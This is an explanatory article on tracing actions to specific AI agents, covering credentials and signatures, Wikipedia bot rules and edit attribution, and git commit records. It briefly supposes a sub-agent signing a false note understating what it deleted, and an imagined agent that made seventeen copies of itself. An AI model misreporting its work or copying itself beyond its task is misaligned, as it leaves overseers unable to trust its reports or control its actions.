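# Attributing actions to specific AI agents in shared digital environments

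## What it means to say who did something online

In computing, attribution means linking a recorded action to whoever or whatever performed it, and to whoever is responsible for it. Investigators of computer break-ins have done this for decades. So have the people who maintain wikis and shared code, because strangers edit the same text and the maintainers need to know who changed what. AI agents now act in these places too. An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions, such as editing, sending or buying, over many steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), when an agent does harm, investigators need to find out which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly calls for establishing which agent did what, on whose behalf,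 and with what authorisation.

Saying who did something online is harder than it sounds, as an imaginary case shows. A residents' association keeps its rules in a shared online document. The secretary gives an AI agent access to the document and asks the agent to cut it to two pages. The agent starts three sub-agents, which work under its direction, and gives each a section to shorten. One of them deletes the paragraph naming the people who may sign cheques. The edit history lists the deletion at 14:32 under the secretary's name, although the secretary was on a train at the time. By 14:34 the sub-agent has finished its task and no longer exists.

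### The ladder from action to responsible party

The question "Who deleted the paragraph?" has at least six true answers, which can be ordered from those closest to the deletion to the people and companies behind it.

| Rung | In the example | What the answer is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Credential: a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is acting | The token that lets the agent into the document | What to revoke, so that no more edits arrive |
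| Account | The secretary's account with the document service | Whom to block, and whose other edits to check |
| Instance: one running copy of an agent, with its own task and memory | The sub-agent that shortened the section | What to switch off, and which run to examine to learn why the paragraph went |
| Model | The language model on which the sub-agent ran | Whom to warn: everyone else who runs agents on it |
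| Operator: the person or organisation that sets an agent running and holds the account it uses | The secretary, acting for the association | Whom to ask for an explanation, and perhaps whom to sue |
| Developer: the company that trained the model | The AI company | Who can correct a fault in the model, and perhaps also whom to sue |

The document service can find the credential and the account in its own logs. Finding out more requires records that other companies hold. The firm that runs the agent software may know which instance had the task, and the model provider, the company that hosts the model, logs each call to it against a customer account. Instance and model are easy to confuse because people use one brand name for both. *AI Identity* (2026) defines the model as a trained artefact that stays the same until someone retrains it, and the instance as one specific execution, on one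 machine, under one cloud account.

How far back anyone needs to trace an action depends on what they want to do. Security researchers made this point well before AI agents arrived. Clark and Landau's *Untangling Attribution* uses the example of an attack in which many hijacked computers flood a website with traffic. To stop the flood, defenders need the network addresses of the attacking machines immediately, but they don't need all of them. A mistake may do little harm, since the owner of a wrongly blocked computer loses access to one site for a few minutes. To bring the attacker to justice, prosecutors need to identify a person, but they can wait. The same goes for the association. If it revokes the wrong token, somebody has to log in again, but suing the wrong company would be a much more expensive mistake.

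Lin's 2016 essay, *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, distinguishes between attributing an act to a machine, to the person who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. In one example, which is close to the case above, an employee named Bill finds that a spreadsheet has vanished from his hard drive. Network records show that his supervisor Susan's computer deleted it the evening before, but Susan says she did nothing to the file. She may have forgotten, or she may be lying. Someone may have tricked her into deleting it, or gained access by impersonating her. The records are accurate, but they are not enough to tell which of these happened. Lin therefore separates the question of who did it from the question of who is to blame, and argues that technical forensics alone cannot answer the second, because the answer also depends on law, policy and politics.

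Agents do not fit this scheme neatly. No one was at the keyboard when the paragraph was removed, so an instance and its underlying model take the place of Lin's human intruder. Lin also largely set accidents aside, since in his account attribution usually becomes a concern once an investigator has found foul play. No one meant the association any harm, but its members still need to know which agent removed the paragraph and on whose instructions. Lin's description of decentralised organisations does apply to an instruction such as "Cut this to two pages". In these organisations, he notes, a leader often states an intent and leaves the rest to subordinates. A subordinate may then do something that he thinks the leader wants but that the leader finds excessive, and it is unclear how responsibility is divided among the people involved.

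Logs can also omit the steps between a person and an action. Authority passes along a delegation chain, from a person to an agent and on to its sub-agents and tools, and ordinary logs often record only the last link. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or how B came to use the add-on. An investigator can identify the immediate executor but can't trace the action further back.

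### Five terms that people confuse

Identification is a claim about who is acting, which the agent's software makes by presenting the secretary's username. Authentication tests that claim. In this case, the document service checks the token and finds it valid. The definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quoted in the Digital Government Hub's glossary, is narrower than everyday usage. It requires a claimant to prove possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a security device, linked to an account. Authorisation means granting a right, as the secretary does by allowing the agent to edit the document. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, expressly allows for a process, as well as a human being, to hold such a right. Attribution comes after the event, when a member of the association traces the deletion to one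 sub-agent, and from there to the secretary's request. Accountability means answering for the deletion, which the secretary does by explaining the loss to the members and restoring the paragraph.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. In the example, authentication worked because the caller held a valid token, but a member who checked only that would blame a person who was on a train and never saw the edit. The edit was also authorised, but the secretary's permission covered every edit in the document, so it does not identify the sub-agent that made the harmful one. Nian and colleagues find that recent work on delegation addresses who is permitted to act, while tracing who caused an outcome across a chain of several agents remains a largely open problem.

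Writers define accountability, the step beyond attribution, in different ways. For actions with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) defines it as a reliable path from an agent's action to a definite legal principal, meaning a person or organisation that the law can hold responsible, with due process controlling who may follow the path. A live public feed of everything an agent does would not meet this definition, since viewers might still not know who is responsible for the agent. Nian and colleagues use the word for an auditor's ability to determine whether a system complied with policy and to assign responsibility if it did not. Their auditor may name a component of the system, such as a sub-agent, as the responsible party. That is useful to an engineer, but the association cannot get an apology or a refund from a sub-agent,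 so the narrower, legal definition seems better for its purposes. Liability law determines what the principal then owes.

### Hashes and digital signatures

Many systems for proving who did what rely on the same two pieces of mathematics. The first is the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function turns a file of practically any size into a string of fixed length, which is 64 characters for the common function SHA-256. Changing one comma in the association's rules produces a quite different string. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which US federal agencies must follow, relies on hash functions for which nobody should be able, with any feasible amount of computing, to find an input that produces a given hash or two different inputs that produce the same hash. A member who kept the hash of last year's rules can therefore check whether today's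 text is identical, but if it isn't, the hash alone doesn't show who changed it.

A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer's software generates a private key, which must stay secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may have. To sign a document, the software computes the document's hash and combines it with the private key. To check the signature, anyone can compute the hash again and use the public key to compare it with the signature.

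RSA, one of the methods that the standard approves, combines the hash with the private key using arithmetic with remainders. Ignoring some padding that real systems add, the signature on a hash *h* is *h*^*d* mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *h*^*d* by *n*. Suppose the public key consists of *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, the private number *d* is 7, and the hash is 4. The signer computes 4^7 = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The checker raises the signature to the power *e*, which gives 16^3 = 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash. A forger would have to work out the 7 from the public numbers, and the obvious way is to split 33 into 3 × 11. This is easy for 33, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, chosen so that splitting them is infeasible.

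If the signature scheme is secure and the private key has stayed secret, a valid signature proves that the key's holder signed exactly this data. The holder may not have reviewed or understood the data, however, and could be a person, an organization, or a program.

The person who holds a signing key may not be the person named on the document. NIST gives the example of a stranger who generates a working key pair, signs a message with it and passes the message off as the US President's. The usual remedy is a certificate, in which a trusted body called a certification authority states that a public key belongs to a particular owner and signs that statement with its own key. Anyone checking a signature then relies on the authority to have verified the owner's identity properly.

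The holder need not be human either. The standard uses "entity" for a person, an organisation, a device or a process, so software can own a key pair. Even when a person owns the key, a machine does the signing. In *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, the cryptographer Schneier (2000) wrote that he had signed thousands of electronic documents without ever doing the calculation himself: "I am not signing anything; my computer is." He argues that a signature authenticates a document only as far back as the signing computer. The mathematics does not establish the link between that computer and its owner. If an agent runs on its owner's laptop and can access the owner's keys, a signature therefore does not show whether the owner or the agent initiated it.

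The holder may also be dishonest. The sub-agent could have put a valid signature on a false note saying that it had removed only repetition.

Many agents use credentials weaker than a signing key. In February, NIST (2026) published a concept paper on applying identity standards to AI agents. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post that draws on the public comments, warns in particular about API keys, which are fixed strings that a program sends with its requests to an online service. An API key does not prove identity, because any person or program that obtains it can use it, and people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A private signing key, by contrast, never has to be sent with the request.

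### How agents differ from human account holders

Current login and logging practices rest on the premise that an identifiable human being carries out each action. So the participants in a closed workshop in Washington observed, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025), and they warned of a growing "traceability crisis" as agents cease to fit it. The misfit has several sources:

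- Anyone with the files or settings can copy an agent, and *AI Identity* points out that a single configuration may run as thousands of instances at the same time.
- Agents share credentials, because people hand over their own passwords and tokens, a habit that NIST describes as already common.
- An agent may live for only a few minutes, so that when somebody notices the damage there is nothing left to switch off and only the surviving records to examine.
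- Agents start other agents, in large numbers if need be: Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, quote the maker of the model Kimi K2.5 as saying that it can direct a swarm of up to 100.
- An agent can change model halfway through a task, if its operator or its software switches to a newer or cheaper one, and a record that names one model is then wrong for part of the work.

People also do some of these things, such as lending each other passwords and delegating. The difference is largely in the effort required. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a sham company. They imagine an investigation in 2030 into a home network that has been using a defence contractor's internet connection. The logs show an agent that identifies itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", and nobody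 will admit to having run it. Any program can print that label, so it doesn't authenticate the agent. Even a genuine label would lead only to a model and its developer, and Arbel and colleagues think a user's mistake or misuse is a more likely explanation. The search for that user would start with one Claude agent and the seventeen copies it had made of itself, and it is disputed whether those are one agent or eighteen.

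When an agent acts through a person's account, the account's records become weaker evidence of what the person did, as well as of what the agent did. Banks and hospitals need non-repudiation, which means that a person who approved a payment or released a medical record should not be able to plausibly deny it later. NIST warns that an agent running under its user's local account undermines this, since it may act without the user's full understanding or consent. If a secretary says the agent made a change, the edit history looks the same whether or not that is true.

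NIST prefers agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. The association's document could then have listed the sub-agent beside the secretary at 14:32. An IT department can require this within a company. NIST acknowledges that it is harder with consumers, because a business has little or no control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may struggle to tell that it is dealing with an agent at all if the customer has shared a password with it.

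## Wikis and their bots, 2001 to 2025

A wiki is a website whose readers can change its pages. Wikipedia, the best known, opened in 2001 and publishes a record of nearly every edit. Programs called bots have worked there alongside people for most of its history. Its volunteers long ago adopted the practice of having each bot act through its own account, which NIST now prefers for AI agents. Anyone can use the public record to find out in seconds which account made an edit. Finding the author of a particular sentence, or the person behind an account, takes much more work.

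### What a wiki records

When someone saves a page, the wiki software adds a revision to its database. The revision holds the page's text after the edit, the time, the editor's account and, if the editor typed one, a summary of the change. Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta (2017) note in *TokTrack* that Wikipedia's database keeps each version of an article whole, not just the differences between versions. They counted about 451 million revisions of 5.3 million English articles up to October 2016. For editors who had not logged in, the software used to publish an IP address, which identifies an internet connection, in place of an account name.

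The software builds two lists from these entries. A page history shows all the revisions of one page in chronological order, and a reader can compare any two. A contributions list shows all the revisions made by one account across all pages. Someone who finds a false statement in an article can use the page history to find the account that added it, then use the contributions list to check what else that account has done.

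IP addresses appeared in these lists mainly because of copyright. According to The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's community newspaper, people who write on a wiki keep the copyright in their text and only give others permission to distribute and change it. The wiki therefore has to credit someone, even if only by IP address. Volunteers later found the addresses also helped them deal with vandals and spammers.

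None of these entries carries a digital signature. A reader who relies on a page history is trusting the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, to have kept it intact. Volunteer administrators can also delete a page, which hides its history from the public.

### Finding the author of a sentence

When one editor deletes a sentence and another restores it, the obvious way of finding its author can credit the wrong person. That method is to step back through the page history until the sentence disappears, then credit whoever saved the next version. Suppose Ana writes two sentences about a bridge, Ben deletes the second, Chloe restores it, and Dev later corrects one word.

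| Revision | Editor | Text after the edit | New words, comparing with the previous version | New words, searching the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | The bridge opened in 1931. It is closed to lorries. | Both sentences | Both sentences |
| 2 | Ben | The bridge opened in 1931. | None | None |
| 3 | Chloe | The bridge opened in 1931. It is closed to lorries. | "It is closed to lorries" | None |
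| 4 | Dev | The bridge opened in 1931. It is closed to buses. | "buses" | "buses" |

Chloe only restored deleted text, but a comparison of neighbouring versions would credit her with writing five words. This happens often on Wikipedia, because editors repair vandalism by restoring text. If a vandal blanks an article with a hundred authors, the volunteer who restores it would appear to have written all of it. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (2016), a study of the discussions in which editors decide whether to delete an article, had to solve this problem before it could identify who wrote each comment.

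Researchers used to deal with it by looking for versions identical to an earlier one and crediting the original authors when they found a match. This method would catch Chloe's edit, but it would miss a partial restoration, in which she puts back Ana's sentence and also changes something else, because the whole page then matches no earlier version.

In 2014 Flöck and Acosta (2014), in *WikiWho*, offered a better method, which looks for reused pieces of text anywhere in the article's past and starts with the large ones. Flöck (2016), in *Making Social Dynamics and Content Evolution Transparent in Collaboratively Written Text*, describes the procedure in full. Every word gets a label with the number of the revision in which it first appeared. The program takes the revisions in order and does the following with each:

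1. It splits the text into paragraphs and computes a hash of each one. If the hash matches that of a paragraph in any earlier revision, the paragraph is a copy. Its words keep their old labels and the program sets them aside.
2. It splits the remaining paragraphs into sentences and does the same with those.
3. It splits whatever is left into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and the symbols that wikis use for links and formatting. It compares these with the leftover tokens of the previous revision, using an ordinary text-comparison tool.
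4. Tokens that match keep their old labels. The program treats the rest as new and labels them with the current revision.

In the example, Chloe's paragraph has the same hash as Ana's, so the program stops at step 1 and still credits Ana with the words. Dev's paragraph matches no earlier paragraph, but his first sentence matches an earlier sentence, so the program sets it aside at step 2. It then compares his second sentence with the one he changed and finds that only "buses" is new. A tool that tracked whole sentences would credit Dev with all five words in that sentence. Git blame, a similar tool for computer code, likewise credits a whole line to the last person who changed it.

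To test WikiWho, Flöck drew 240 tokens at random from 40 articles, and three researchers separately searched the page histories by hand for the revision in which each token first appeared. Paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk then checked 80 of the answers, with ten workers per answer, and on average 89% of them agreed. Flöck excluded three articles for technical reasons and four tokens on which the workers could not settle, leaving 218 tokens. WikiWho found the right revision for 95% of these, compared with 77% for the best earlier method. The gap was widest for articles with 5,000 to 10,000 revisions, where WikiWho scored 93% and the earlier method 64%. For articles with 100 to 500 revisions, the gap was not statistically significant.

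These figures may slightly overstate the programs' accuracy. Flöck replaced three tokens whose origin the three researchers could not agree on, and he concedes that such cases might also have been hard for the programs. An error in one word out of twenty hardly matters for statistics about an encyclopedia, but it matters to an editor accused of writing one libellous sentence, so the accuser should check the revision itself.

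The procedure is particularly weak at attributing restored text that has been reworded. If Chloe had put the sentence back as "It is now closed to lorries", neither the paragraph nor the sentence would match an earlier one. Ben's version also has no leftover words to compare with hers, so the procedure would credit all six words to Chloe.

People can also disagree about what counts as the same word. Flöck imagines an editor who writes "A theory is" in front of one claim, and another who later writes the same three words in front of a different claim in the same article. He considers the later editor the author of her three words, because she used them to assert something else. A method that looks only at a word's immediate neighbours may credit the first editor instead, which seems wrong if the purpose is to find out who called the second claim a theory.

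In 2017 Flöck and colleagues published the results of running an extended version of WikiWho on the whole English Wikipedia. The run took about 25 days on a server with 20 processor cores and traced 13.5 billion tokens, including deleted ones. But the program handles each article separately, so if an editor moves a paragraph from one article to another, it credits that editor as the paragraph's author in the new article.

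### From an account to a person

WikiWho traces text to a revision, which is recorded under an account name or an IP address. In August 2007 Virgil Griffith, a graduate student, launched WikiScanner, a website that matched some 34 million edits by logged-out editors with public registers of who owns which block of IP addresses. Anyone could look up a company and see what people on its network had changed. Most of the edits it turned up were minor or harmless.

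WikiScanner could tie an edit to an organisation's network but could not show who had typed it or whether the organisation knew. CongressEdits, an automated Twitter account launched in 2014, had the same limitation. It posted edits made from the US Congress's network, which visiting journalists, tourists and lobbyists use as well as staff. Both tools covered only edits by people who had not logged in, so editors could easily avoid them by logging in.

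Investigators usually need information from outside the wiki to link an IP address to a person. In May 2005 a logged-out editor wrote an article falsely suggesting that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been involved in the Kennedy assassinations. A critic of Wikipedia traced the address to a delivery company in Nashville, but the editor's name became known only when an employee confessed.

For some purposes, it is enough to identify the organisation behind an action. In May 2009 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that rules on serious disputes, voted 10 to 1 to block all addresses owned or operated by the Church of Scientology, after years of conflict over articles about it. The committee did not have to establish who had made each edit, and individuals caught by the block could ask for an exemption. Clark and Landau describe the same trade-off for a flood of hostile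 traffic, where defenders act on an address and accept some mistakes.

An account name hides an editor's IP address from the public, and Wikipedia does not check what account holders write about themselves. An editor called Essjay claimed to be a tenured professor of religion with a doctorate, and *The New Yorker* repeated the claim in July 2006. In early 2007 it emerged that he was 24 and had neither the post nor the degree. By then he had been editing under the name for about two years, and other volunteers had given him several positions of trust. Although his description of himself was false, the edit history was accurate, because all the edits under that name were made by the same man.

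One person or group can also run many accounts, which Wikipedians call sockpuppets. In 2013 volunteers found and blocked about 250 accounts connected with Wiki-PR, a firm that sold Wikipedia editing to its clients. The Wikimedia Foundation then changed its terms of use to require paid editors to disclose whom they work for. In 2015 volunteers uncovered a larger network of 381 accounts, nicknamed Orangemoody after the first account they found. Its operators approached businesses whose draft articles had failed Wikipedia's review and extorted money from them. Each account's contributions list was correct, but an ordinary reader would have thought the accounts belonged to 381 unconnected volunteers. If ten of them agreed in a discussion, it would have looked like a consensus.

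Connecting such accounts takes data that the public cannot see. A small group of trusted volunteers can access it through a tool called CheckUser. Wikimedia's *CheckUser policy* (2005) took effect in November of that year. These volunteers can look up the IP addresses from which an account has edited, or list all the edits and login attempts made from an IP address, including those of logged-in users.

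A matching IP address is evidence, but not proof, that two accounts belong to the same person, since two students in one library may share an address. One person may also use several addresses, because internet providers reassign them. Wikipedia's page on IP users warns that this makes it hard to tell a newcomer from a returning editor. Investigators therefore also look at behaviour, such as whether two accounts edit the same obscure articles or use the same odd phrases.

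Volunteers who investigate accounts also have to act quickly. Wikimedia's *Data retention guidelines* require the Foundation to delete, aggregate or de-identify automatically collected personal data within 90 days. A volunteer who becomes suspicious of an account in September can't compare IP addresses from May and has to rely on the public edit history. The rule benefits everyone else, because nobody can steal or demand data that the Foundation no longer holds.

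For more than twenty years, unregistered editors had the least privacy. Wikimedia's *Trust and Safety Product/Temporary Accounts* acknowledged that anyone who looked for such an editor's IP address would find it. An IP address can reveal a person's approximate location and sometimes their employer. Wikipedia's page on temporary accounts mentions editors in places hostile to Wikipedia, who risk political persecution, and editors whose connections someone might attack with a flood of traffic.

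The English Wikipedia stopped displaying the IP addresses of logged-out editors on 4 November 2025, as The Signpost (2025) had announced the month before. Bri, Soni and Oltrepier (2025) reported in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* that more than a thousand other wikis had already made the change. Anyone who edits without logging in now automatically gets a temporary account, with a name like "~2025-01234-78", tied to a cookie in their browser. Administrators and certain other trusted users can still look up the IP address. Open Terms Archive's *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses* describes a later policy change that forbids these users from publicly linking a temporary account to its IP address when they explain a block.

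The public cannot see where logged-out edits made since the change came from, so nobody could use them to build another WikiScanner and show that a company's staff had altered its article. However, the change has made it easier to group edits from the same browser, because the cookie links them until it expires or the user deletes it, whereas an IP address could change overnight or serve an entire school.

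### The rules for bots

Bots usually make up less than 0.1% of a Wikipedia edition's users, but they made about 15% of all edits across the language editions in 2014, according to *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016). Most do simple, repetitive work such as repairing links or undoing vandalism. They are ordinary scripts without the freedom of an AI agent. Even so, Wikipedia's volunteers had to decide how machines should behave on a site built for people some twenty years before AI agents became common, and the rules they wrote still work.

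On the English Wikipedia, a volunteer committee called the Bot Approvals Group administers these rules. The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008) dates the group to March 2006. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) traces it in some form to 2004.

The most basic rule is that a bot edits from its own account. Adam Shoreland, a programmer, edits by hand as Addshore and runs a bot called Addbot, so anyone reading a page history can tell his edits from the program's. A separate account also lets an administrator block the bot without blocking its owner. The rule depends on the operator's honesty, since an operator can edit by hand from the bot's account or run a script from a personal one.

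Every bot also has an operator, whom other editors can find and question. Many operators make this easy by naming the bot after themselves, as Cyde did with Cydebot and Xqt with Xqbot. Often only the operator's username is known, which is enough to get a bug fixed or a permission withdrawn but would be little use to someone who wanted to sue. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, a bot loses its approval, after a week's notice, if neither it nor its operator has been active for two years. This reduces the risk that an old program starts up again with no operator to respond to problems.

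Before a bot may edit articles, its operator must get approval for a specific, well-defined task. The operator publishes a request describing the task and the technical details. According to Wikipedia's dictionary of bot terms, any editor may comment on it, even an unregistered one. The bot then goes through a trial before it is approved. The request stays on file, so anyone who comes across a strange edit can compare it with what the bot had permission to do. Geiger and Halfaker mention a developer on the German Wikipedia who caused a controversy by taking a bot beyond its approved task. This kind of approval works much less well for AI agents such as TomWikiAssist, which appeared on Wikipedia in early 2026, than for programs that do one thing, because an agent's next task is hard to describe in advance.

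An approved bot normally gets a flag, a marker on its account that identifies it to the software as a bot. The flag makes it easy to separate machine edits from human ones. It also hides the bot's edits by default from the list of recent changes, where volunteers watch for trouble, so some approval groups leave certain bots unflagged. Flags are an incomplete record of past bots, because an account often loses its flag when the bot retires, and the software kept no history of removals until November 2011. Geiger and Halfaker, looking for all past and present bots, found 2,529 accounts through the database and another 3,993 in categories that volunteers had compiled by hand.

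Operators must respond when other editors raise a problem, and the group can revoke the approval of those who do not. If a bot malfunctions or exceeds its approval, any administrator can block it temporarily without waiting for the operator, using only the account name. Operators still need to respond after a block because they have to find and correct the fault.

Bots on the English Wikipedia must leave informative edit summaries. Many include a link to the discussion in which editors decided on the change, so a reader can trace an edit to the people who asked for it. But a bot writes whatever summary its developer programmed, which may not match what the bot did. In July 2016, a bug made a bot called CyberBot II delete parts of references instead of adding links to archived copies. It continued to label these edits "Rescuing 1 sources". Another bot, AnomieBOT, kept repairing the damage,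 and the two reverted each other 396 times before CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed it. Someone reading only the summaries could not have told which bot was at fault.

### Were the bots fighting?

Tsvetkova and colleagues used edit records to study how bots interact. They searched every edit made in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010 for reverts, in which one editor undoes another's work by restoring an earlier version. Over the ten years, bots on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while humans reverted other humans an average of 3 times. The average for bots was 24 on the German Wikipedia and 185 on the Portuguese. Some pairs of bots reverted each other for years, and bots were more likely than humans to revert each other in turn.

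Tsvetkova and colleagues treat these reverts as disagreement and describe them as sterile "fights". They suggest that the reverts arose because individual volunteers ran bots without a formal way to coordinate with other owners. They also note that the bots' high totals do not mean bots are more prone to conflict than people, since bots edit far more and a smaller share of their edits are reverts. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. A central database called Wikidata took over those links in 2013, which the researchers believed had ended the conflict.

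Geiger and Halfaker had each been active on Wikipedia for over ten years, and this account did not match their experience. They collected 924,945 reverts between bots, 561,936 of them in articles, from seven language editions up to the end of 2016. Then they investigated individual cases by reading the approval requests, discussion pages and style rules that applied at the time.

One of these cases concerned Xqbot and DarknessBot, which Tsvetkova's team had mentioned in interviews as an example of conflict. Both bots repair double redirects. A redirect is a page that forwards readers from an alternative title to the real article, and if someone renames the article, the redirect leads to another redirect. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on Japan–United States relations, and Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Some months later another editor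 removed the spaces, citing the style rules, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the text from before Xqbot's edit, so a computer counts the change as one bot reverting another. Both bots were running the same code for the same purpose. Any disagreement was between the two editors who had renamed the article, and they may only have been following different versions of the style rules.

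Addbot is an even larger example. In March 2013 it removed links that other bots had added to articles, which produced 146,614 reverts in 20 days. This was the planned clean-up after Wikidata took over the links. The Bot Approvals Group had granted Shoreland's request for permission, and other language communities had approved it too.

To find out how common genuine conflict between bots was, Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts using more than 60 patterns in the edit summaries and checked samples of the actual changes. Redirect repairs and links between languages accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. The median time between an edit and its reversal was 62 days, longer than would be expected in a conflict, and in 93.9% of cases the reverted bot never reverted back on the same page. They estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts, and no more than 4%, were genuine conflict.

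Some bots did get into real conflicts. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics, wrote links in a long form. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This went on unnoticed from April 2010 to October 2012. Wikipedians had already found and resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined.

Geiger and Halfaker's reply is weaker evidence against the earlier numbers than it may seem. It covers a different period, and about two-fifths of its reverts in English articles date from 2013, the year of the link clean-up. Tsvetkova and colleagues also followed pairs of bots across the whole encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker counted exchanges on a single page. Two bots can revert each other many times on different pages without going back and forth on any one of them. Geiger and Halfaker were both experienced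 Wikipedians, and one worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they may have been inclined to view the community's rules favorably. Their classification also relies heavily on edit summaries, although they did check the changes themselves.

But the two teams largely agree that the bots were mostly maintaining links, and Geiger and Halfaker explain why much better. The logs were complete and recorded each revert under the right account at the right time. Treating a revert as conflict assumes that the bot objects to the edit it undoes, which is a poor assumption when an editor has changed a title or a policy and the bots are updating pages to match.

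The explanation for a bot's edit may lie outside the page it edited, as a short dispute between RussBot and Cydebot shows. In August 2009, editors decided to rename the category for games on the Super Nintendo console. An administrator told Cydebot to move the articles to the new category but forgot to remove an instruction on the category page that sent them to the old one. RussBot followed that instruction and moved the articles back, and Cydebot soon reversed RussBot's edits. The articles' histories show two bots undoing each other's work, but the administrator who caused the dispute edited none of those articles. RussBot's developer found the mistake only by looking at the category page.

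## Git commits and signatures, 2005 to 2025

Git is a program that records changes to a set of files, usually the source code of software. Linus Torvalds wrote it in 2005 for the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and most software projects now use it. Unlike a wiki, which runs on one server that attaches an account name to every edit, Git needs no central server. Each developer has a full copy of the project, called a repository, and records changes on their own computer before sharing them. That computer also supplies the name on each change. Git uses hashes to reveal tampering, but a hash can't show whether the name was true when the change was recorded.

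### What a commit contains

A commit is git's counterpart to a wiki revision. O'Reilly's *Basic Git Concepts* lists its parts, which come from two places:

| Field | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | A hash that covers every file in the project at that moment | Git computes it |
| Parent | The hash of the previous commit | Git copies it |
| Author | Name, email address and time for the person who wrote the change | The developer's settings and clock |
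| Committer | Name, email address and time for the person who put the change into the repository | The developer's settings and clock |
| Message | A description of the change | The developer types it |

A commit's author and committer are often different people, because maintainers add changes that others send them. The author and committer times can differ even when the names match. In an example commit from a Packt cookbook, John Doe is both author and committer, but the author time is 12:26 and the committer time is 14:30. This happens when a developer revises a commit, since git normally keeps the author time and updates the committer time.

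Git identifies each commit by a hash of all these fields together. For commit number *n*, with *H* standing for a commit's hash:

*H*ₙ = hash(treeₙ, *H*ₙ₋₁, authorₙ, committerₙ, messageₙ)

Each commit's hash depends on the previous commit's hash, so changing an old commit changes the hash of every commit after it. Suppose the residents' association moves its rules into git. Ana adds a rule that allows two dogs per flat, Ben adds one about bins, and Chloe adds one about parking. Later someone changes the limit in Ana's commit to three. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones, which usually have 40 characters.

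| Commit | Parent | Hash | Parent after the change | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana: dogs | none | 3f9a | none | a64b |
| 2. Ben: bins | 3f9a | 81c2 | a64b | 5e10 |
| 3. Chloe: parking | 81c2 | d07e | 5e10 | c938 |

Ben's and Chloe's rules are the same as before, but their commits have new hashes. Anyone who wrote down "d07e" can tell that the history has changed, and can compare the two versions to find out how. The chain also proves the order of the commits. Chloe's commit contains the hash of Ben's, so she must have made hers later. The recorded times are much weaker evidence, because anyone can set a computer's clock.

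These guarantees depend on the hash function. Git traditionally uses SHA-1. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, and git has since adopted a version of SHA-1 that detects that kind of attack. Shortened hashes, which developers often use in conversation, are easier to imitate. The kernel developer Kees Cook mentioned in an email to Torvalds that he had made a commit whose hash begins with the same characters as that of the first Linux commit in git (Cook, 2025).

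Git does not verify the names recorded in a commit. If Ben enters Ana's name and email address in git's settings, his next commit will list her as author and committer, and its hash will still be valid.

### The commits rewritten under Torvalds's name

In May 2025 a tool put false committer names on thousands of Linux commits, whose hashes showed that they were not the originals. On 31 May Cook asked Torvalds to take four commits from his repository into the kernel. Torvalds found many other commits in the repository that listed him as the committer but that he had not made. One was a merge, a commit that joins two lines of work. Its hash began with f8b59a0f90a2, and the original's began with 9d230d500b0e, according to the complaint Cook quoted in his first reply.

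Torvalds (2025) wrote that evening that there were 330 such merges under his name and more than 6,000 copies of other people's commits. The copy he examined looked identical to the original except that it lacked some signature information. That difference alone changed the copy's hash, which changed the parent hash in the next commit, and so on down the chain.

Torvalds thought someone must have done this deliberately, because git's ordinary tools for rewriting history list the person using them as the committer. He asked Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the site where most kernel maintainers keep their repositories, to disable Cook's account. Ryabitsev did so, and speculation about an attack on Linux spread quickly (Corbet, 2025, *Hardening fixes lead to hard questions*).

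Cook first suspected a failing disk. He then went through his reflog, a log git keeps on each developer's computer, and traced the damage to b4, a tool kernel developers use to manage changes. He had asked b4 to add a colleague's approval to one commit. The tool printed that it had found 39 commits to work on, but he missed the number and later overrode his own checks on what he uploaded. When he repeated the command on a clean copy, it produced the same false commits with the same hashes.

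The matching hashes are strong evidence that b4 made the copies, since a one-second difference in a recorded time would have changed the hashes. They don't prove that Cook ran the command by accident. But Cook had explained every step, and Ryabitsev (2025) said he was "100% convinced" that there was no malicious intent. Ryabitsev restored the account on 1 June, and Torvalds accepted a corrected set of changes the same day.

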